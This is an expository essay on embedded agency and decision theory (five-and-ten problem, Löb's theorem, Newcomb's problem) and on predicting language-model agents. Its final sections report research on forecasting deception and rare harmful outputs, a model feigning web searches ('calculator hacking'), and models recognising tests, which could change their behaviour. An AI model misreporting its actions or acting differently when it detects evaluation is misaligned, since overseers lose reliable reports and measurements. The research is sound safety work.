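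He adds that an agent can't save effort by going straight to the only action it can output, because it has to compare the options to find out which action that is. Someone had to make such comparisons to fill in McCarthy's lookup table, so the table is only an apparent counterexample.

In *The Ultimate Source*, Yudkowsky explains the feeling of freedom as the result of having several reachable options and not yet knowing which one we will take. We may then mistake our own uncertainty for something undetermined in the world. A commenter objected that nobody ever doubted that people have this kind of control, so the definition avoids the real dispute. That is a reasonable objection to Yudkowsky's account as a definition of free will, but it doesn't count against the account as an explanation of the feeling. The phrase "if I wanted to" also has a well-known difficulty, since someone with a severe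 phobia of dogs would stroke a dog if they wanted to, but may be unable to want to.

### The five-and-ten problem

Yudkowsky's planner doesn't need to know its own code. Suppose instead that an agent A is part of a program U, which represents the whole universe and returns the agent's payoff. The agent can read the code of both. It also has a formal system S, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, in which it looks for proofs of statements of the form

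if A() = a, then U() = u,

where A() is the agent's action and U() is its payoff. It then takes the action with the highest payoff it has found.

An agent that chooses by proving what each action pays can take $5 even when it could take $10. Let A() be the agent's action and U() its payoff, where the code of U pays 5 for taking 5 and 10 for taking 10. In logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. So if the agent takes the $5, "if A() = 10, then U() = 0" is true because A() is not 10. An agent that proves this statement before it proves "if A() = 10, then U() = 10" will compare 5 with 0 and take the $5.

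Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that is certain to make this mistake. It looks for a proof that taking 5 pays x and taking 10 pays y, with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes 5, and otherwise it takes 10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if it takes 10 it gets 0". The argument then runs:

1. Suppose that S proves P.
2. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds a proof in which taking 5 pays more, so it takes 5.
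3. It therefore gets 5, which makes the first half of P true. It doesn't take 10, which makes the second half true.
4. So if S proves P, then P is true. S can prove this itself, because steps 1 to 3 use only the code of A and U.
5. By Löb's theorem, S proves P.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is that if a formal system S proves "if S proves P, then P" for some statement P, it also proves P. According to an article in the magazine Inference, this is surprising. If the axioms of S are true, anything S proves is true, so "if S proves P, then P" holds for every P, but S can prove this only when it can also prove P itself.

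Nothing that the agent proves here is false. It gets the smaller sum through valid reasoning, and thinking for longer would not help.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they rigged the example by making 10 the default. An agent without a default might look for short proofs first, and in a universe this simple it would take the $10. However, rewriting U as an equivalent program that is harder to analyse makes the useful proofs longer but leaves the misleading ones about as short as before.

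The order of the search therefore matters, and *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how. Suppose that for each action the agent goes down a list of possible payoffs and records the first one for which a proof exists. If S proves that the agent won't take an action, S also proves every statement about what that action would pay, so the agent records the payoff at the top of the list. If the list for the $10 note starts with 0 and the list for the $5 note starts with 5, the agent takes the $5. If both lists start with 10 and the agent settles ties in favour of the $10 note, it takes the $10.

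An agent that gets its proofs from someone else is also at risk. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), the programmer Vladimir Slepnev describes one that fails because a malicious helper gives it a misleading proof. Checking the proof does not protect the agent, because the proof is valid.

### A rule that blocks self-prediction

Slepnev had already published a repair, based on an idea of Vladimir Nesov's, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The agent follows three steps:

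1. If S proves that the agent will not take some action, it takes that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action, it finds a payoff that S proves would follow.
3. It takes the action with the highest payoff.

The first step is called "playing chicken with the universe". It requires the agent to determine when no proof exists, which no ordinary program can always do, for the same reason that none can solve the halting problem. Slepnev therefore gives the agent an imaginary device, a halting oracle, that determines whether S proves a given statement.

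Now assume that S is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Suppose S proved that the agent won't take the $10. The first step would then make the agent take the $10, or another action S had ruled out, so S would have proved something false. A sound S therefore can't rule out either action. It also can't prove that the agent will take the $10, because that would rule out taking the $5.

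This also removes the misleading proofs. S can prove that taking the $10 pays $10. If it could also prove that taking the $10 pays $0, it could conclude that the agent won't take the $10, and we have just shown that S can't prove that. The agent therefore finds only the correct payoffs and takes the $10.

We have now predicted the agent's action, which S cannot do, because we assumed that S is sound and S cannot prove that about itself. Assuming only that S is consistent would not be enough, since a system that never proves a contradiction can still prove falsehoods. Slepnev corrected his post after a reader pointed this out.

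Let K be everything that S can prove. K rules out neither action and gives no probability for either, so the action is arbitrary relative to K. The code and the oracle's answers together do determine the action, and the agent would take the $10 in every replay. A real program could follow a similar rule without an oracle by checking only proofs up to some maximum length. S could then prove what the program does by tracing each of its steps, but the proof would be too long for the program to find before acting. Both versions of the agent are contrapredictive towards their own proofs.

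Benson-Tilsen proved that, in his model, an agent is guaranteed the best payoff only if it starts every list with a value at least as high as the highest possible payoff. This has the same effect as playing chicken, because a proof that the agent won't take an action would make that action look as good as possible. He calls the strategy unappealing because the agent deliberately limits its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

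The LessWrong post *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* offers a simpler diagnosis, that the agent treats a proof that it will do something as a reason to do it. In the post's example, someone choosing between coffee and death follows the rule "if I can prove that I will choose death, I choose death, and otherwise I have coffee". By Löb's theorem, they choose death. The diagnosis seems right, but the proof-based agent's code doesn't contain such a rule. The agent behaves as if it did because, in logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. A full repair therefore needs a better account of what would happen if an agent did something it isn't going to do.

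### Does uncertainty solve the problem?

An agent could use probabilities instead of proofs. It would evaluate an action A by the probability of each outcome B given A, which is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

If the agent is certain that it won't do A, this is 0/0, which has no value.

One response is that no real agent can be certain of what it will do, since its hardware might fail. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that the resulting expectations may be absurd. For example, a robot might almost always take the left path and go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It would expect going right to lead to disaster, because a robot with damaged circuits is likely to do other foolish things. It would therefore keep going left, however good the right path was.

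Engineers can also make an agent try a random action now and then so that it learns the results. This works in many repeated situations, provided the agent can't tell when it is about to act randomly. It fails when the results depend on whether others could foresee the action. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. A single random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have predicted it. The agent could learn from this that stealing is worthwhile, but if it adopted stealing as a policy, the interviewer would see that in the code and not hire it.

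People don't have this trouble when choosing between banknotes. When asked what would happen if they took the $5, they think of having $5 and don't consider what taking it would imply about their own minds. Demski and Garrabrant think nobody yet understands how people do this.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that Löb's theorem also makes several logics widely used to model agents inconsistent if the agents can reason about themselves. Some of these logics assume that anything an agent knows is true, so they contain "if the agent knows P, then P" for every P. When knowledge also meets the conditions of Löb's theorem, every P follows, including false ones. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid the inconsistency.

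### Programs that ask about themselves

Agents that can read each other's code face a similar problem. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices is possible, because the losing program would always switch. If each program tries to predict the other by running its code, neither finishes.

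*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) solves this with an oracle that sometimes answers at random. A program can query the oracle about whether a program M, possibly itself, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer yes with any probability.

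Now take a program that asks whether it will output 1 with a probability greater than 0.5, and then does the opposite. It outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 0.5, the oracle would have to answer yes every time. Then q would be 1 and 1 − q would be 0, which is a contradiction. If 1 − q were below 0.5, the oracle would have to answer no every time, and 1 − q would be 1. The only possibility left is

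1 − q = 0.5, so q = 0.5.

The oracle answers at random, so the program outputs 1 half the time, and no answer is wrong. The random answers ensure that a self-confirming forecast like this one exists, even though the program's response changes abruptly as the forecast changes.

If a program copies the oracle's answer, the oracle's definition allows the program to output 1 with probability 0, 0.5 or 1. The program's code and the definition therefore don't fix the probability. Once we also specify how the oracle answers in this case, the output is random if the probability is 0.5 and determined if it is 0 or 1.

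Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists for all programs of this kind, and use it to build agents that choose the action with the best expected results. When these agents play a game, they reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, each chooses heads with probability 0.5. These agents can treat each other as ordinary parts of their environment, whereas game theorists usually have to list the players separately from the rest of the world.

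No one could simply build a reflective oracle, but according to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), some strategies based on such oracles are limit-computable. This means a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although it may never detect that the guesses have settled. Some of these strategies approach a Nash equilibrium even if the players don't know which game they are playing at first.

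### Newcomb's problem

In 1969, the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the best-known puzzle about making a choice that a predictor has already forecast. Of two closed boxes, the first contains either $1 million or nothing, and the second contains $1,000. You can take the first box alone or take both. The predictor has already put the million in the first box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. It has made this kind of prediction hundreds of times and has always been right.

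| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory judges an action by what it causes. In Newcomb's problem, your choice can't change what is already in the boxes, so the theory recommends taking both, which pays $1,000 more than taking one, whatever they contain. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what you should expect given that you take it. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Someone who takes both boxes can then expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, while someone who takes one can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, so evidential decision theory recommends taking one.

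*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) recommends treating a choice as the output of a function that may be running in more than one place. If the predictor has modelled your way of deciding, its model gives the same output as you do, so you should choose the output with the best results overall, which is to take one box. Slepnev's proof-based agent also takes one box. In his version, U calls A once to fill the boxes and again to make the choice, so S can prove that taking one box pays $1 million and taking both pays $1,000.

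Defenders of taking both boxes reply that the puzzle merely rewards irrational people. One can always invent a problem that pays people for following a silly rule, such as choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes people will take, not to how they decide, and that anyone can take only one box.

This is a good answer to the charge of unfairness, but it doesn't settle the dispute. A causal decision theorist can agree that it pays to become a person who takes one box, and still think that taking both is rational once the contents of the boxes are fixed. Functional decision theory also has to say what would have happened if a deterministic function had given a different output, the same problem that arose with the banknotes. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that you control exact copies of yourself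 completely and rough models of yourself much less, but ask how this would work in detail.

### Deterministic, random and arbitrary choosers

In Newcomb's problem, if the chooser is a deterministic program, the predictor can run a copy of it. The program's deliberation still matters, although some people conclude that it is pointless because the choice is already settled. The predictor gets its answer by tracing that deliberation, and a program that deliberated differently might have found a different amount in the box.

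Now suppose that you use a quantum device to take one box with probability p. The predictor can learn p but not the result, and the original story doesn't settle what it should do. If it runs a copy of you with a separate quantum device, it fills the first box with probability p, and your expected payoff is

1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p).

The expected payoff is highest when p, the probability of taking one box, is 1, so always taking one box is best. If the predictor instead fills the first box whenever p is above 0.5, you can choose p = 0.51 and expect $1,000,490, while the predictor is right only 51% of the time. To prevent this, the predictor would have to leave the box empty for anyone who chooses at random.

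If your choice is arbitrary relative to everything the predictor can find out, nothing could explain a long record of correct predictions. It might still be possible to limit the probability to a range. If you take one box with a probability somewhere between 0.95 and 1, a predictor that always expects you to do so will be right at least 95% of the time on average. But then the million is in the box even on the rare occasions when you take both. On the evidential calculation, taking one box is better only if

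P(million | you take one) − P(million | you take both) > 0.001.

Here the difference is zero, even though the predictor is accurate. If the 99% predictor is equally accurate about both choices, the difference is 0.98. The important factor is how closely the predictions follow your actual choices, and a predictor can't follow an arbitrary choice at all.

### What the predictor must contain

Aaronson would take one box in Newcomb's problem. You could base your choice on anything, such as whether the name of an obscure childhood friend has an even number of letters. He infers that a reliable predictor would have to simulate you in such detail that the simulation would be a second copy of you. While you are deciding, you can't tell whether you are the original or the copy. If you are the copy, your choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

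Suppose you think you are equally likely to be the original or the copy, and in either case you care equally about how much money the original gets. Taking one box then has a 0.5 chance of gaining $1 million and a 0.5 chance of giving up $1,000, for an average gain of $499,500. Even a causal decision theorist could accept this reasoning. If Aaronson's speculation about freebits is right, the reasoning would not apply to people with freebits in their brains, because nobody could make an exact copy of them.

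But a predictor may need much less detail. People could choose based on a childhood friend's name, but few would, and someone who had read a philosopher's articles on the subject could predict that philosopher's choice fairly well. This prediction would not require a copy of the philosopher, so Aaronson's reason for taking one box would not apply.

People also disagree about whether anyone has ever faced such a choice in real life. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argued that none of the real situations people had proposed was a true Newcomb problem, and challenged others to describe one in full. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) responds with scenarios in which a predictor could be significantly accurate, and analyses how accurate the person choosing should believe the predictor is.

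## What fixes the output of a language-model agent, and how well it can be predicted

A predictor in Newcomb's problem can forecast a deterministic program by running a copy of it. This method may fail for most current AI agents, which consist of a language model and ordinary software that lets it use tools. Running the same model twice on the same text often produces different results, even with settings that are supposed to remove all chance. The model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The software gives the model a task, carries out any command it writes, such as opening a file or running a test, and adds the result to the text for the model to continue.

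### How a model picks the next token

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training has adjusted. Its context is the text so far, including instructions, messages, tool results and whatever the model has already written. From the weights and the context, the model calculates a score zᵢ for each token i in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

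pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set.

Suppose there are only two tokens, "yes" with a score of 2 and "no" with a score of 1. At temperature T, the probability of "yes" is then 1/(1 + exp(−1/T)).

| Temperature | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
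| 2 | 0.622 | 0.378 |

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. The formula doesn't work at a temperature of zero, so by convention the model always picks the token with the highest score, which here is "yes".

At a temperature of 1, the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and outputs "yes" if the number is below 0.731. The number normally comes from a pseudo-random generator, which starts from a value called the seed. If K contains only the weights, the context and the temperature, "yes" is random relative to K. If K also contains the generator's state, it determines the token.

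### Replays that anyone can run

Van Inwagen's rollback argument imagines God resetting the universe to replay an agent's choice. One can replay a language model's choice by saving the context and sampling again. The output should be the same if the seed is also the same. If each replay uses a fresh seed and the model gives "yes" a probability of 73%, the share of "yes" outputs after 10,000 replays will almost certainly be between 71% and 75%.

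Buchak objected that nobody had shown that Alice's choice has a probability that the frequencies across replays would converge to. That objection doesn't apply here, because the software uses the softmax probability to pick the token. The frequencies converge by construction, so the result is no evidence that human choices behave the same way.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the context up to that point. There is therefore a definite probability that an agent's next message will delete a file, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the messages that would delete it. Over a longer conversation, the probability also depends on what other people write. If their replies have no definite probability, the agent's later behaviour may not have one either.

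### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where no token is chosen at random and every run should match. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported a test of this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* in September 2025. It gave the open model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

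All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The cause was rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they have the same problem. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens have almost the same score, it can change which one scores higher, and the model then continues from a different text.

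The order of addition changes because a server processes requests from several users in one batch, and the size of the batch varies. With only one request, the chip may split a sum between several processors to keep them all busy, while with many requests it may give each processor a whole sum. The number of other users can therefore change the answer, although the answer includes nothing from their messages.

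Thinking Machines Lab points out that the calculations a model uses to produce text generally don't depend on the order in which processors finish their work, although many engineers had blamed that order for differing answers. Given the same set of requests, the server would return exactly the same answers. When the company switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

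The user's prompt and settings determined the answer only once K also included the batch size. The user could not see the batch size, just as a visitor to Hadley's tea-drinker cannot see the slow cog. The split of 992 to 8 reflects how busy the server was during the test and might differ with other traffic, so it is not a probability that belongs to the model. An output that varies for no apparent reason is therefore weak evidence of chance until someone has checked for inputs missing from the list.

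### The full list of inputs

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, state exactly what a reproducible server should guarantee. Let Y be the output for a prompt x and a seed s, when the other requests are C, the request's position in the batch is p and the order of arrival is a. The guarantee is

Y(x, s; C, p, a) = Y(x, s; C′, p′, a′)

for any other requests, positions and orders of arrival. It holds only if the weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of the model between processors stay the same. An agent also receives replies from tools and people, so its list is longer.

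| What affects the output | How it might change | How to keep it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer updates the model | Keep the old version |
| Context | The instructions include today's date | Save the complete text |
| Sampling rule and temperature | The operator changes a setting | Record the settings |
| Seed | The software picks a new one for each run | Save the seed and the number of draws |
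| Hardware, software and number format | The request goes to a different type of chip | Use the same set-up |
| Other requests in the batch | The server gets busier | Use methods that remove the effect of batch size |
| Replies from tools | A web page changes or a search times out | Restore the files and replay recorded replies |
| Replies from people | A user asks a different follow-up question | Replay recorded messages |

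Hardware can greatly affect a model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, with the model always choosing the highest-scoring token. With a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of up to 9% across the combinations. The variation almost disappeared with 32-bit numbers.

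Tools and people are harder to control than hardware. A recording of a tool's replies is useful only while the agent makes the same requests. If the agent opens a different file, the recording contains no reply to that request, and someone has to restore the files as they were. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also lists ambiguous instructions, tool errors, time limits and retry rules as sources of variation between runs.

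### What reproducible output costs

Fixing the order of addition prevents a chip from using the fastest method for each batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's test of a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first reproducible version and 42 seconds with an improved one. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced the overhead to about 34%.

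Making output reproducible can still slow a server much more. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured a server that was producing 931 tokens per second for 11 requests. When one request needed reproducible output, all 11 had to use slower routines, and the total fell to about 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates text in the usual fast way, then recalculates recent tokens in groups of a fixed size and goes back if any differ. More than half of the requests never had to go back.

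Zhao and colleagues instead process each new prompt alone and pad later batches with dummy entries to keep them the same size. In one comparison, a step of text generation took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with routines that work the same way at any batch size, and 32.6 with their method. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the size and layout of the batch, but only to protect a chosen request. *Vosti* (2026) describes software formally proven to produce reproducible output for each request under stated assumptions. According to *Vosti*, SGLang, vLLM (a similar program) and the AI company DeepSeek have already brought reproducible modes into production systems.

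So engineers can remove the effect of batch size if they accept slower inference. But being able to reproduce an output doesn't by itself let them predict it, because someone still has to run the model once to find out what it is.

### How small differences grow

Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no further stretch of matching text. The important question is whether these differences change what an agent achieves, since two texts can differ in wording and mean the same.

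Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much agents' results vary between runs on 500 real software problems. They combined three models with two sets of agent software and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. Each combination's best run solved between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points more of the problems than its worst run. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, and it cut one agent's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%.

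In one pair of attempts at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first attempt, the model searched a single file and later put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole folder, examined more of the program and solved the problem.

Another agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. In five attempts, it solved 52.9% of them at least once, but only 15.5% every time. If each attempt at each problem had an independent 34.4% chance of success, these figures would be about 88% and 0.5%. The agent must therefore solve some problems reliably and others almost never, while its success on the rest varies by chance between attempts.

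Small differences have more chances to affect the outcome of a longer task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, found that results varied most on complex tasks involving several applications and least on simple operations within a single application.

When two agents work together, each agent's messages become part of the other's context. Suppose a forecaster has a 0.99 probability of predicting the important content of each message correctly, given that all earlier forecasts were right. The chance of getting all 20 messages right in a ten-round exchange is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. For 100 messages, it is about 37%. If the agents share a server, one agent's requests can also change the batch size for the other.

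An agent's final result may be much easier to forecast than the messages it writes along the way. For example, if an agent keeps correcting its code until a test passes, many different sequences of messages can lead to the same result, so a forecaster who needs only the result can ignore most differences in wording.

### Which task will fail, and which attempt?

Researchers have built programs that monitor a running agent and predict whether it will fail. They often evaluate these programs by AUROC, the probability that a failed attempt receives a higher risk score than a successful one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

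Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, show how a high score can mislead. An agent attempted each of two programming tasks ten times. It solved the easy task nine times and the hard one once. Suppose a predictor gives every attempt at the easy task a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task a risk of 0.9. There are ten failures and ten successes, so there are 100 pairs to compare. The predictor ranks 81 correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong, so its AUROC is

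(81 + 18/2)/100 = 0.90.

But it cannot distinguish one attempt at the same task from another, so its AUROC within each task is exactly 0.5.

The same thing happens in large collections of attempts. In one of about 80,000, a score based only on how often the agent had failed at each task had an AUROC of 0.945. Predictors that used the agent's first few steps generally had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task. The researchers calculated that stopping doubtful attempts early would help only if the AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the computing budget.

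They also studied two models with public weights, each of which had attempted the same 500 tasks ten times. They fed the recorded tokens back into the models and trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict success from the activations, the numbers a model calculates while processing text. The average AUROC within a task was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. The software project the agent was working on could be identified almost perfectly from the activations, but they contained very little information about whether a particular attempt would succeed.

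Part of this failure is unavoidable, because every attempt at a task can start with the same weights and context. If only the seed will differ, the model's activations are identical before the agent acts, so no examination of the model can show which attempt will fail. Once the agent has acted, the attempts differ and some information appears. In one collection, AUROC within a task rose from 0.509 after one step to 0.598 after ten.

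Stronger agents were harder to predict. AUROC within a task was 0.832 for the weakest of 17 models, and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The researchers present this only as a correlation, since the models differed in other ways. A possible explanation is that weak agents make obvious mistakes early, while strong agents fail in subtler ways.

### Forecasts from activations

Forecasting how often a model will succeed is easier than forecasting whether a particular attempt will. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from before a model had written anything. The probes were trained to predict whether the most common of five answers to each question would be correct, across several sets of mathematics problems.

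When GPT-OSS-20B was set to reason briefly, the probe's AUROC was 0.78. At the highest reasoning setting, the model's success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell to 0.64. A more complex probe reached 0.76, so some of the information was still there in a form that the simpler one missed, but the complex probe did worse at ranking a different set of questions by success rate. It is not surprising that the starting activations are less predictive when the model reasons for longer, since more of the reasoning happens after the forecast.

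The researchers used the probes' forecasts to send each question to a suitable model, and matched their best model's accuracy on one set of problems at up to 70% lower cost.

In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) collected four answers from the model Qwen3.5-9B to each of 500,000 prompts. They then trained other programs to use the model's activations while it read a prompt to predict its average activations while it answered. Some of these programs also predicted how much the answers would vary, but they overestimated the variance by 30% to 96%.

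The predicted activations helped forecast unwanted behaviour such as deception. For all four groups of behaviour tested, one version of the method did better than a probe that used only the activations from reading the prompt, though some gains were small.

Activations from an older model, Qwen2.5, predicted the newer model's answers almost as well as the newer model's own activations. They also predicted the answers of Gemma 4, which is from a different company. This suggests that much of what these methods detect is about the prompt, such as its subject and difficulty, rather than the model that will answer it.

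### Why having the weights is not enough

Someone with the weights can calculate the exact probability of each possible next token in any given context. But they still don't know which contexts the agent will encounter, and there are far too many to test them all.

Even for a single context, the calculation covers only the next token. If a model has just two plausible tokens at each of 100 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible continuations. The probability that the model will lie is the total probability of the continuations in which it lies, and there are too many to add up one by one. Forecasters instead estimate it by running the model many times and counting how often it lies.

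A shortcut would have to connect the weights to behaviour without running every step of the model. Probes are attempts to find one, and they work for some broad features. Researchers do not yet have a general way to predict from billions of weights what an agent will do in a new situation. Such shortcuts may exist, since a process can be computationally irreducible as a whole and still have predictable features.

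### Forecasting rare behaviour

Running a model and counting works badly for behaviour that is rare in tests but likely to occur when millions of people use the model. If each of a million requests has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always took the highest-scoring token, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when it answered each request 10,000 times at a temperature of 1. For Olmo-3-7B, the corresponding shares were 0.3% and 17.9%.

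The researchers then sampled from altered versions of the models that misbehaved more often, and corrected for the difference. This let them estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from only 500 answers. But harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be of little use in predicting the response to another.

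Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, dealt with this by studying the most dangerous requests in a sample. Each request has some probability of producing the bad behaviour, and Q(n) is the level of that probability that only one request in n exceeds. They found that −log Q(n) often falls roughly as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by about the same factor.

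Suppose Q is 10⁻⁶ for n = 100 and 10⁻⁵ for n = 1,000. Then −log₁₀ Q falls from 6 to 5, which multiplies it by 5/6. Applying the same factor for each further tenfold increase in n gives 4.17 for n = 10,000 and 3.47 for n = 100,000, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 requests is a probability of about 3 in 10,000. The actual method takes logarithms twice, then fits a line to the ten highest results in the sample.

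When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close. This helps a developer tell a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for most other purposes.

Most of the misuse forecasts concerned the probability of one harmful sentence, because that is quick to calculate. The experiments on misaligned actions, such as seeking power, tested only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using multiple-choice questions that the same model wrote. All the models in the study were from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families, which are now several generations old. The method assumes that future requests will resemble the sample, but people who want to misuse a model can change their requests when the old ones fail.

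### Rehearsing a release

A developer can predict how a new model will behave by testing it on real conversations instead of invented questions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's version of this method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The company takes conversations with an existing model, removes everything after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. The share of replies that contain a given kind of misbehaviour is the forecast for the new model, which the company compares with the rate it measures in real use after release. OpenAI announced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it had started using the method in its safety reviews.

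The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across three releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Even a poor method could get a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others.

A better baseline is the forecast that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was no better. It did have an advantage where behaviour had changed, and was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

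Its largest error was for what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, so, as in the Feynman experiment, something outside the saved text affected the output. The researchers estimate that if the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, their largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

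Agents that change files or use websites make the environment harder to reproduce. In a separate experiment with coding agents, another model simulated the tools, and a third model had to tell the real continuation of a task from the simulated one. At first, the third model mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original files, the recorded attempt, past tool replies and read-only network services.

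Real conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of those from ordinary use. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the test changes the behaviour it was meant to measure, and the forecaster has the same problem as an embedded predictor, even without announcing a forecast.

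### Can a model predict itself?

One could ask a model what it would do instead of examining it. *Looking Inward* (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behavior better than another model can. The researchers trained one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained a second model to predict the first model's answers from the same data. On new kinds of tasks, each model was better at predicting itself than another model was. The researchers concluded that models have privileged access to information about themselves.

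*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that the two models may differ in their training or abilities. A model is also more similar to itself than to any other model. If similar models predict each other well, a model should predict itself well without observing its own workings. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), critics who accounted for similarity found that a model had no further advantage in predicting itself.

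*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews another experiment that avoided some of these difficulties. Researchers trained models to make choices using randomly chosen weights for different attributes, so the models could not guess the weights from common sense. In a separate conversation, they asked the models how much each attribute had mattered. The reports had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove the choices, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for models without the training. The trained models might still have learned a fact about their preferences without observing how they made each decision.

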